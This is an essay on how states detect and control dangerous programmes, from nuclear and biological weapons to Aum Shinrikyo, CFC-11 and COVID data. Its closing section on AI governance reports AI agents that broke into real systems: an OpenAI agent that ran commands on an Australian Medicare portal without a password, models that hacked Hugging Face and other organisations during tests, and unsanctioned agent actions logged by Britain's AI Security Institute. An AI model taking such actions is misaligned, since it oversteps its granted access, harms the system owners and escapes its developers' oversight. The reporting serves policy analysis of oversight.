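Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were democracies when they began. Liberal institutions did little to stop them, largely because so few people knew about the programmes. Harry Truman learned the details of the American project only after he became president in 1945. In January 1947 a handful of British ministers decided to build a bomb without telling the full Cabinet, and Parliament heard of it in a brief answer sixteen months later. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe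 nuclear programmes as unusually secretive and discretionary even in democracies. They note that in 1969 India's atomic energy officials decided to build a small reactor without asking the prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

Courts, voters and newspapers can act against a weapons programme only if they know about it. When programmes were debated publicly, the debate sometimes affected the outcome. Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb for two decades and gave up in the late 1960s, after a long debate in which opponents could organise, publish and vote. The evidence shows that citizens of democracies have a chance to object to such weapons if they find out in time, but not that democracies refuse to build them.

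### How Iraq and Libya got in their own way

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and officials. Her summary in Good Authority, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), describes two rulers who weakened their states to protect themselves and then could not manage a complicated project. Saddam Hussein split Iraq's administration into competing parts. Muammar Gaddafi went further and dismantled Libya's institutions to create what he called a stateless state.

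Some of Libya's nuclear staff stayed away because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was poor. Laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be expanding. Egyptian employees effectively went on strike for better conditions during a conflict between Egypt and Libya in 1977. Iraq had much better scientists, but they stuck with the technologies they preferred even when these did not work, and their managers hid delays and failures from Saddam. Saddam knew they were not telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them.

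Here, low administrative capacity protected everyone else, because a government that can't find out whether its engineers have come to work will struggle to enrich uranium. The protection was uneven, though. Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its programme, which inspectors then dismantled. Neither ruler made the bomb his main priority, so they failed partly through lack of effort. A more determined leader might have done better with the same offices and staff, and North Korea did build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer also chose two programmes that failed, so her work shows how personal rule can wreck a programme but not how often it does.

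Iraq lacked the capacity to protect the nuclear material it already had. When Saddam's government fell in April 2003, looters broke into the nuclear site at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Villagers took barrels that had held uranium and used them to store water.

Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 after NATO aircraft had attacked his forces. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes have since lost their regimes and their lives. Other rulers who want the bomb for personal safety will have noticed, and Way and Weeks warn for this reason that overthrowing one such leader may make the rest more determined to get it.

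### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had the organisation that Gaddafi lacked. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise for vaccines and medicines, as cover for a greatly expanded weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height, and the state could recruit, pay and supply them and keep nearly all of them quiet.

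The convention made cheating easier because it provided for no inspections. A government that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating but could not inspect its facilities.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that a shift had started work without replacing an air filter. He was not there and heard this from colleagues.

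The army did not warn the city's doctors, who at first took the illness for pneumonia. About a week later a pathologist, Faina Abramova, recognised anthrax during an autopsy. Health officials then vaccinated tens of thousands of residents and told them infected meat was the cause. People continued to fall ill for about six weeks, so a warning on the first day would have given doctors time to treat many of them with antibiotics before they had symptoms. Secrecy about the weapon therefore probably caused some of the deaths.

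The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. Soviet officials repeated the story about meat to foreign scientists throughout the 1980s. It was believable because livestock in the region did sometimes have anthrax, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a longtime opponent of biological weapons, considered it plausible. But Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

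In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to interview families and map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind on 2 April had blown that way. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was by then Russia's president and had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, admitted that the military had caused the accident.

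Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the wider programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. He described an effort far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The programme had by then continued for about fifteen years despite a treaty banning it.

In the United States, public scrutiny has helped restrain weapons programs, but it has not always come quickly. When thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in March 1968, the army denied responsibility. Within days, a senator's office released a Pentagon document showing that the army had tested a nerve agent there just before the deaths. Congressional hearings followed. In 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests, and President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because of the incident. The army had also sprayed bacteria that it believed to be harmless over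 San Francisco in 1950, but the public did not find out for 26 years.

Free institutions also do not guarantee that a government keeps control of its pathogens. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

### The A. Q. Khan network

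The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, and took Urenco's designs home. From 1976 he ran an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Few countries would openly sell Pakistan what the laboratory needed, so Khan bought it through front companies and engineers willing to help in Europe. His government gave him plenty of money and asked few questions about how he spent it.

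From the late 1980s Khan used the same contacts to sell equipment or designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 1990 an intermediary offered his help to Iraq, whose officials suspected a trap. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant, at a price usually put at up to $100 million. It had been unable to get its own scientists to the laboratory, but it could now buy much of what they had failed to make. Much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave it up, so the purchase had not made Libya able to run a plant.

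The business was spread over several countries, and most suppliers did not need to know what the finished plant was for. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled orders and shipping. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of precision parts, and its managers told the police they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in South Africa and Turkey supplied other equipment. In Dubai's free-trade zones, traders could transfer goods and change the paperwork with few questions from customs. Malaysia and Dubai were prosperous and orderly, but they regulated this kind of trade weakly, and Malaysia had no general law on exporting such parts.

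American and British intelligence services eventually infiltrated the network. One of their sources was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 the owner of a German ship, the BBC China, agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found parts being shipped from Malaysia to Libya through Dubai. Gaddafi gave up the programme two months later, but he had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, so the seizure was not his only reason. Libya then handed over documents that exposed its suppliers.

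The intelligence services had also been slow to act. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the 1970s not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. Watching a suspect can reveal his partners, but Khan sold nuclear technology to at least three governments in the meantime.

In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without official approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later withdrew the confession and said the army had known. Some of the shipments to North Korea would have been hard to arrange without military help, so his later account is at least plausible. If it is true, Pakistan's generals let him sell the technology rather than losing control of it. Pakistan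 never put Khan on trial, perhaps partly because a trial might have settled whether the army knew.

### Which control was missing?

The Soviet Union had enough enforcement capacity to hide a programme the size of a city and remove the records of a fatal accident within weeks. It lacked a newspaper, court or legislature that could contradict the army, and foreign inspectors had no right to enter. Without these checks, preserving evidence of the accident fell to two pathologists, who hid their notes. Nobody could read the notes for more than a decade, and a stronger KGB would probably have found them.

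Pakistan had elections for part of this period, but its elected leaders had little say over the nuclear programme. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister in 1989, reportedly learned more about it from a CIA briefing in Washington than from her own generals. Nobody outside a small military circle could examine Khan's accounts, travel or stores. More soldiers at Kahuta would have kept out thieves, but they would not have stopped Khan, who ran the facility and was selling the designs himself. An auditor independent of Khan and his patrons could have asked how he owned so many houses on a modest government salary.

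Malaysia and Dubai lacked ordinary export controls. They needed a list of controlled goods, an office to license exports and customs officers who would inspect shipments, none of which required them to watch their populations. In April 2004, the Security Council made export control laws compulsory for every state in Resolution 1540. Until then, a firm in Malaysia could make parts for a uranium enrichment plant and send them to Dubai without an export licence.

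## Do liberal and illiberal states differ in controlling private hazards and epidemics?

States usually have a motive to stop dangers that come from private people or a virus. A ruler may want a nuclear bomb, but hardly any ruler wants a sect to make nerve agent or a factory to make a banned gas. The state may still not know about the danger, lack the legal power or equipment to act, or act too late. A nerve-agent attack in Japan and an illegal chemical trade in China show how control can fail where liberal limits on the state are strong and where they are weak. The COVID-19 pandemic allows a comparison of nearly every country.

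### Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. They killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000. Japan was a rich democracy with a capable bureaucracy and little crime, and its police had planned to search the sect's buildings two days later.

The sect had drawn public attention by autumn 1989, when the magazine Sunday Mainichi exposed its initiation rituals and the huge sums it charged for them. A reporter on the series also heard a rumour that Aum was burning bodies, and he later told a court that he regretted not pursuing it, according to The Japan Times' *Editor rues not probing Aum for body burning story* (1997). The same year a lawyer who represented followers' families disappeared with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in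 their home but made no arrests.

In April 1994 a group of lawyers told the police in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo, that Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, was preaching about sarin. On 27 June Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned against Aum, records that the lawyers went back to the Kanagawa police in September.

The police were slower to see the danger. Takashi Kakimi, who became head of criminal investigations at the National Police Agency in September 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the agency did not regard Aum as dangerous at the time. *The Sentencing of Asahara* reports that after the Matsumoto attack the local force wrongly suspected a resident named Kono and did not formally apologise to him until 2002. Within about a month of the attack, however, the same force had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum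 front company, according to the FCCJ, Tokyo's foreign press club.

Kakimi described the next few months in interviews for The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) and in a book reviewed in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 1994 | The National Police Agency orders soil samples from near an Aum compound in Yamanashi, where fumes have killed plants |
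| 16 November | Its laboratory reports traces of sarin in the soil |
| 25 November | Officials plan a search within two to three months, with 600 investigators |
| 15 December | Senior officials meet for an hour and conclude that a search is premature |
| 24 February 1995 | Officials decide to search in early March, with about 3,000 investigators |
| 28 February | Aum members abduct a man in Tokyo, which brings in the Tokyo police |
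| 17 March | The agency and the Tokyo police effectively settle on 22 March |
| 19 March | They meet again but cannot agree on the arrangements |
| 20 March | Aum attacks the subway |

The police therefore had physical evidence for 124 days before the attack. Of these, 71 passed between the meeting at which a search was judged premature and the decision to carry one out. Under the November plan, they would have searched the compound by 25 February.

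### Religious freedom or poor coordination?

Many Japanese blamed the delay on the legal protection of religious bodies. The Tokyo government had registered Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989, and the police seemed reluctant to investigate a registered religion. If that explanation is right, people died because of a liberal freedom, and the case supports Bostrom's demand for stronger preventive policing.

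Kakimi gives other reasons. He told The Asahi Shimbun that the police wanted to base the search on two cases in which Aum had allegedly confined people, but lacked the evidence to arrest the suspects. The Tokyo police, who had the necessary staff and equipment, joined late. According to the review of his book, only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, because the police knew of no Aum crime in the capital before the abduction. Officials also feared for the lives of officers who would have to enter a sarin plant, and the police needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency.

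The law gives Kakimi some support. Under Japan's Religious Corporations Law, officials can still apply other laws to a religious body that harms the public, and courts can dissolve such a body. The Tokyo District Court used that power after the attack because Aum had set up a sarin production facility, and the Supreme Court upheld the order, according to *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation*. The more important legal gap was that Japan did not specifically ban making or possessing sarin until April 1995, though such a ban would not have restricted worship. Traces in the soil were therefore not proof of an offence by themselves, which probably explains why the police tried to base the search on the confinement cases.

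Still, a retired police chief has reasons to blame a shortage of evidence rather than timidity, and religious caution fits the conduct of other officials better. Building regulators knew that Aum was putting up illegal buildings and did nothing. Child welfare officials failed to help children living in poor conditions inside the compounds. Neither group had to coordinate 3,000 investigators or risk exposure to sarin. They may have feared accusations of persecution, or wanted to avoid trouble with a sect that often sued its critics. Respect for religion probably helped Aum grow undisturbed before 1994, but a shortage of evidence, jurisdictional problems and indecision better explain the last four months.

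Poor coordination among Japan's police also had partly liberal origins. The national police had persecuted religious sects and political dissidents before 1945, and the American occupation broke them up to prevent this from happening again. Prefectural forces were a later compromise between local and central control. In 1996 parliament let them operate outside their own prefectures against crimes that crossed prefectural boundaries. This dealt with much of the coordination problem without giving the police power to search people at will.

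An earlier search might not have prevented an attack. Aum apparently attacked the subway to distract the police from a coming raid, and plans for an earlier raid might also have leaked, since Aum had six followers in the Tokyo police. After the Yomiuri Shimbun reported the soil results on its front page on 1 January 1995, Aum destroyed its stock of sarin and disguised the plant. It then had to make the batch for Tokyo in haste, so the article may have saved lives even though it also warned the suspects.

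### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every state has joined, required all countries to phase it out by 2010. China, which has one of the lowest liberal scores in the world, had a strong record of compliance, but from about 2013 some of its factories secretly began to make and use the gas again. Yang (2024), in *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that a likely motive was the higher price of legal alternatives, which rose because China had tightened building standards while phasing out a common substitute.

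Foreign scientists found the gas in the air. In 2018 a team led from the American atmospheric agency announced that global emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, to 25 per cent above their 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. To find out where the gas came from, researchers used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where levels rose when the wind had crossed polluted parts of China. They assumed that

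y = Hx + ε

where y is the list of extra amounts measured at the stations, x is the list of unknown emissions from each area, and ε is error. H comes from weather records and gives the amount that one tonne released in each area would add at each station on each day. A statistical procedure then finds the emissions that best account for the measurements.

Eastern China released about 7,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2008 and 2012, much of it from old foam and equipment. Its emissions rose to roughly 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, then fell to about 5,000 tonnes, plus or minus about 1,000, in 2019. NOAA attributes at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has traced all of the rest, because few monitoring stations cover other parts of Asia, Africa and South America.

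The stations could identify provinces but not factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, bought and tested samples and spoke to company executives. *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* says the agency confirmed that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11, and that the executives' accounts suggested this was common in the industry. The investigation also suggested that officials rarely inspected foam factories, according to UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

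At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called the report's claims baseless, but by November China had described its own monitoring system as "extremely weak". Yang explains that the ministry closely watched about 50 licensed chemical producers, but the foam industry consists of many small firms. Inspectors could find CFC-11 in a foam mixture only by testing it, and they lacked the equipment and procedures to do so because nobody expected the gas to return.

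UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives China's account of the crackdown. Officials inspected 1,172 firms in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan (roughly $34,000). They destroyed three illegal plants, and police arrested two main suspects in the third case. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 factories that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product, because 16 factories are much easier to monitor than thousands of foam makers.

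Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, but we still don't know how much of the fall resulted from the raids. Inspectors seized about 43 tonnes at the three plants, just over 0.5% of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. A press release on the German science service idw also notes that Chinese officials reported finding only small quantities. Larger producers may have closed before inspectors arrived, or inspectors may have missed them.

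Emissions of two related gases fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. China was running a general campaign against polluting factories at the time, which may have shut down some of the producers before the scandal broke. Even so, the threat of punishment probably mattered, and a state with less capacity could hardly have sent inspectors to every province within months.

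### Why did democracies report more COVID-19 deaths?

During the pandemic, official figures made democracies look worse than autocracies. They also made weak states look good. UNU-WIDER's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* found that countries with the weakest institutions had lower measured rates of infection and death. But a death entered the official figures only if someone diagnosed the disease and the government published the result, so

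reported deaths = actual deaths × share reported

Suppose a democracy has 1,000 deaths per million people and reports 90 per cent of them, while a dictatorship has 1,500 and reports 40 per cent. The democracy reports 900 deaths per million and the dictatorship 600, although the dictatorship's actual death rate is 50 per cent higher.

Excess deaths avoid much of this problem. They are the number of deaths from any cause in a period minus the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis. A Cato Institute article on differences between regions adds that death totals are hard to falsify because each death is recorded in many separate registers. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full, and lockdowns reduce the figure by preventing traffic accidents, so it isn't an exact count of COVID-19 deaths.

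Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared both measures for up to 175 countries. Democracies had far more reported deaths, but the difference came mostly from under-reporting in autocracies. With excess deaths, there was no clear overall difference between the two kinds of government. The researchers then allowed the effect of democracy to depend on state capacity, which one can write as

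D = a + bV + cS + dVS

where D is excess deaths, V is the level of democracy and S is state capacity. One more point of democracy changes deaths by b + dS, so if d is negative, democracy becomes more beneficial as capacity rises. Knutsen and Kolvani found this pattern. Among high-capacity states, democracies had fewer actual deaths than autocracies, and high-capacity democracies also reported their deaths most accurately.

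A statistical test provides some separate evidence of manipulation. In many sets of numbers that grow over a wide range, the first digit is 1 about 30 per cent of the time and 9 less than 5 per cent of the time, a pattern called the Newcomb-Benford law. Invented figures often deviate from it. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) found that democracies' figures were less likely to deviate. The test cannot prove fraud, because accurate figures can also deviate when a successful lockdown stops them from growing in the usual way.

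Excess death figures are also imperfect, because many poor countries do not register every death and researchers estimate their totals from statistical models. If a model predicts deaths partly from a country's politics, a later comparison of democracies and autocracies will partly reflect the model's assumptions. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge that the estimates contain errors and advise care with the figure for any single country.

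Their data also end before China lifted its restrictions in December 2022. Outside estimates of deaths in the following weeks exceed a million. China's strict controls had probably saved a great many lives before then, so any assessment of its government's performance depends on the period covered.

### Trust, corruption and capacity

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, looked for social conditions associated with fewer infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. They corrected infection rates for under-reporting and adjusted them for factors such as income, altitude and season. They then tested the adjusted rates against 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health care, and ten of politics and society.

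Official preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had significantly fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If these relationships are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections. Doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40 per cent, with a plausible range of 24 to 51. The team also tested electoral democracy but does not highlight any association with it.

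State capacity may still matter despite these results, because Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income first and tested everything else on what remained. Rich countries usually have capable states, so this method counts any benefit that the two share as an effect of income. In the simplest case, if capacity and income correlate at 0.79, as they do in Hanson and Sigman's index, the method would detect only 1 − 0.79², or about 38 per cent, of capacity's true effect. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, extended the analysis with a second data set and found a larger role for state capacity, while confirming that trust mattered. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) also found that more effective states did better once it controlled for other differences.

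Trust is not a liberal institution either. A government can win it by being competent, and people in a dictatorship may say in surveys that they trust the government only because they are afraid not to. But surveillance can reduce trust, as informers did in East Germany. If trust does reduce infections, a state that watches its people closely may learn more about an outbreak but lose some of the cooperation it needs to stop it.

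### Did capacity or openness fail first?

The Japanese and Chinese cases went wrong at different points.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew early | Lawyers, reporters and neighbours, some of whom told the police | Foam makers and their suppliers, who profited from silence |
| Who could act | Prefectural police and prosecutors | The environment ministry and its local offices |
| What delayed action | Weak evidence for a warrant, divided jurisdiction and caution | No routine tests, many small firms and no independent monitoring |
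| What ended it | A mass search two days after the attack | Foreign measurements and publicity, followed by inspections |

In Japan openness produced warnings, but the state failed to use them. It had high general capacity but could not quickly assemble a force with jurisdiction, protective clothing and grounds for a warrant. In China the first failure was that the ministry did not hear from, or did not listen to, the many people in the industry who knew about the problem. The ministry later supported a hotline that offered informants rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Once the facts were public, the ministry moved much faster than the Japanese police had.

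In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19, much as the KGB had hidden the evidence at Sverdlovsk. Yet the government locked down the city within weeks. Knutsen and Kolvani cite research showing that democracies waited for more deaths before imposing such restrictions. Open societies can therefore learn of a danger sooner but act on it later, which weakens the case for liberal institutions when speed is essential.

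A free press and independent courts do not guarantee early discovery either. Volkswagen sold cars in Germany and the United States for years with software that cheated on emissions tests, and researchers exposed the cheating only after measuring exhaust on the road. An obscure chemical in building foam could also have escaped notice in a democracy.

The two cases don't show that China would have stopped Aum or that Japan would have caught the foam makers, because one was a murder plot by a small group and the other a profitable practice across an industry. Both are also famous because control failed, and nobody keeps an equally good record of the sects and factories that officials stopped in time. The COVID-19 studies cover many more countries but only one virus, and neighbouring countries shared its variants and copied each other's policies, so their outcomes aren't independent. A lockdown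 in the first week might matter more than honest statistics against a much deadlier disease, while people's willingness to follow advice for years might matter more than speed against a milder one.

### Detection from abroad

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect from another country because it stays in the air for decades, has no natural source, and drifted towards stations that scientists had already built downwind. Even so, five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its announcement. By contrast, the traces of sarin were in the soil beside Aum's compound, where no foreign station could have measured them.

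Epidemics are only partly visible from outside a country. Other countries eventually discover a virus, but only after it has crossed borders. To count the deaths, outsiders usually need the country's own death records. Researchers can check a government's claims about COVID-19 if it keeps good records and publishes them. Turkmenistan, which still reported no cases after almost two years, gave researchers very little data to check its claim against.

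Foreign detection can therefore replace some domestic openness when the hazard leaves a distinctive trace outside the country, but it cannot replace the power to enter a building. The scientists and campaigners who exposed the CFC-11 trade depended on Chinese inspectors to end it, and on China's wish to appear compliant with a treaty that had funded part of its transition. Yang notes that China avoided any formal finding of blame. In 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations. By then measurements had raised suspicions about another controlled gas, HFC-23.

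## Where are AI developers weakly governed today?

Chinese inspectors could enter the factories that used CFC-11, but many AI developers work where no inspector has the right to enter their premises, often in rich countries. A weakly governed jurisdiction is one whose authorities lack the law, the means or the will to enforce rules on a given activity. Sudan, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) illustrate these three gaps. The United States, which leads the world in AI, relies largely on its developers' promises.

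### Four situations

Sudan lacks the means to enforce even an excellent AI law. It was already one of the least capable states when its army and a paramilitary force went to war with each other in April 2023. Like Somalia, Sudan is an unlikely place to train a frontier model, but someone there can rent compute in another country or download an open model, whose files the developer has published. Cloud companies can refuse suspicious customers in any country, but nobody can recall a model after someone has downloaded it.

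Australia has capable officials and courts, but at the end of 2026 it had no law requiring developers to report what their models do. It also has few AI facilities to inspect. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), lists Australia among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Australians mostly use models trained abroad, though planned gigawatt-scale sites could change that.

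The UAE comes closest to being a state that could govern AI developers but lacks the will to. According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, it has two AI bodies with enforcement powers, but its only binding rules on general-purpose AI come from a financial free zone in Dubai. The government can secure compliance when it wants to, since a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. It is also competing hard for data centres. Its lack of will is still an inference, and one of the two bodies dates only from June 2026 and may yet use its powers.

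In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

| What is missing | Example | What developers and users could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Sudan | Use open models and compute rented from abroad |
| Law | Australia | Use rented compute and finished models; train frontier models only if very large sites open |
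| Will | UAE | Train frontier models, as long as American chips keep arriving |
| Binding federal rules | United States | Train frontier models, as several companies already do |

### What twenty governments have written down

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and territories, plus the European Union, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. France and Canada qualify because their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, have models below the frontier in estimated training compute. The researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, accepting only original texts. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded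 an absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Only 85 (22 per cent) of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding. Only two of those six, one in EU law and one in South Korean law, apply to the company that built the model.

Even these two laws cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires that the model be state of the art and its risks severe. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has to meet the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

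Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body that can evaluate models, but none of these bodies has a duty to monitor breaches of prohibitions. Of the 31 bodies that governments have created or proposed specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and a Kenyan office proposed in a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, disclosed in July 2026 nineteen events in its tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But it tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to change a model.

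More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the regulated party. A regulator can still look for breaches even without a formal duty to do so. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps.

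The study measures what governments have written, so it can miss how much control they have in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the sample contains no binding Japanese law. A developer in California has less to fear from that ministry than a Tokyo bank that must deal with it for decades. The sample also leaves out the weakest states and military and national security rules, which governments often do not publish. Its results therefore describe civilian rules in fairly capable jurisdictions, where one might have expected smaller gaps.

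### The Australian Medicare portal

By this count, Australia had 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but its binding ones covered particular sectors. No binding rule in Australia or elsewhere outside the EU required a model's developer to report a serious incident.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, the agent found that it could make the server run instructions without a password by sending them through the portal's public reporting page. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, then created a small test file on the server. It also got into three other systems. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had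 opened individual patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss it. On 10 September the company sent a five-paragraph email to a general address that staff checked once a day. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own and then had its own delays, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official emails and texts.

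OpenAI emailed Australia 84 days after the intrusion. It took roughly seven weeks to find out what its agent had done and another five to report it. A law that requires immediate reports can shorten only the second delay. The first delay depends on how closely a developer monitors its own systems and whether the server's owner notices unauthorized commands.

TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and Kwon said the changes had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a later intrusion within 48 hours. An Anthropic executive told the hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records for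 similar intrusions into Australian government services and found none. No Australian official had the power to check either company's statement.

The Australian government has accepted every recommendation of a review it ordered after the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* says developers will have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator will be able to evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose such an incident.

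The known harm was small, but the portal could just as easily have held patient records, and Australia would not have learned of the breach any sooner.

### Enforcement powers in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply.

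The European Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the office is at least trying to reach developers in both leading AI states. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

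In October the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had attacked other organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had found that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, regulators cannot use the Act against poor containment until the containment has failed.

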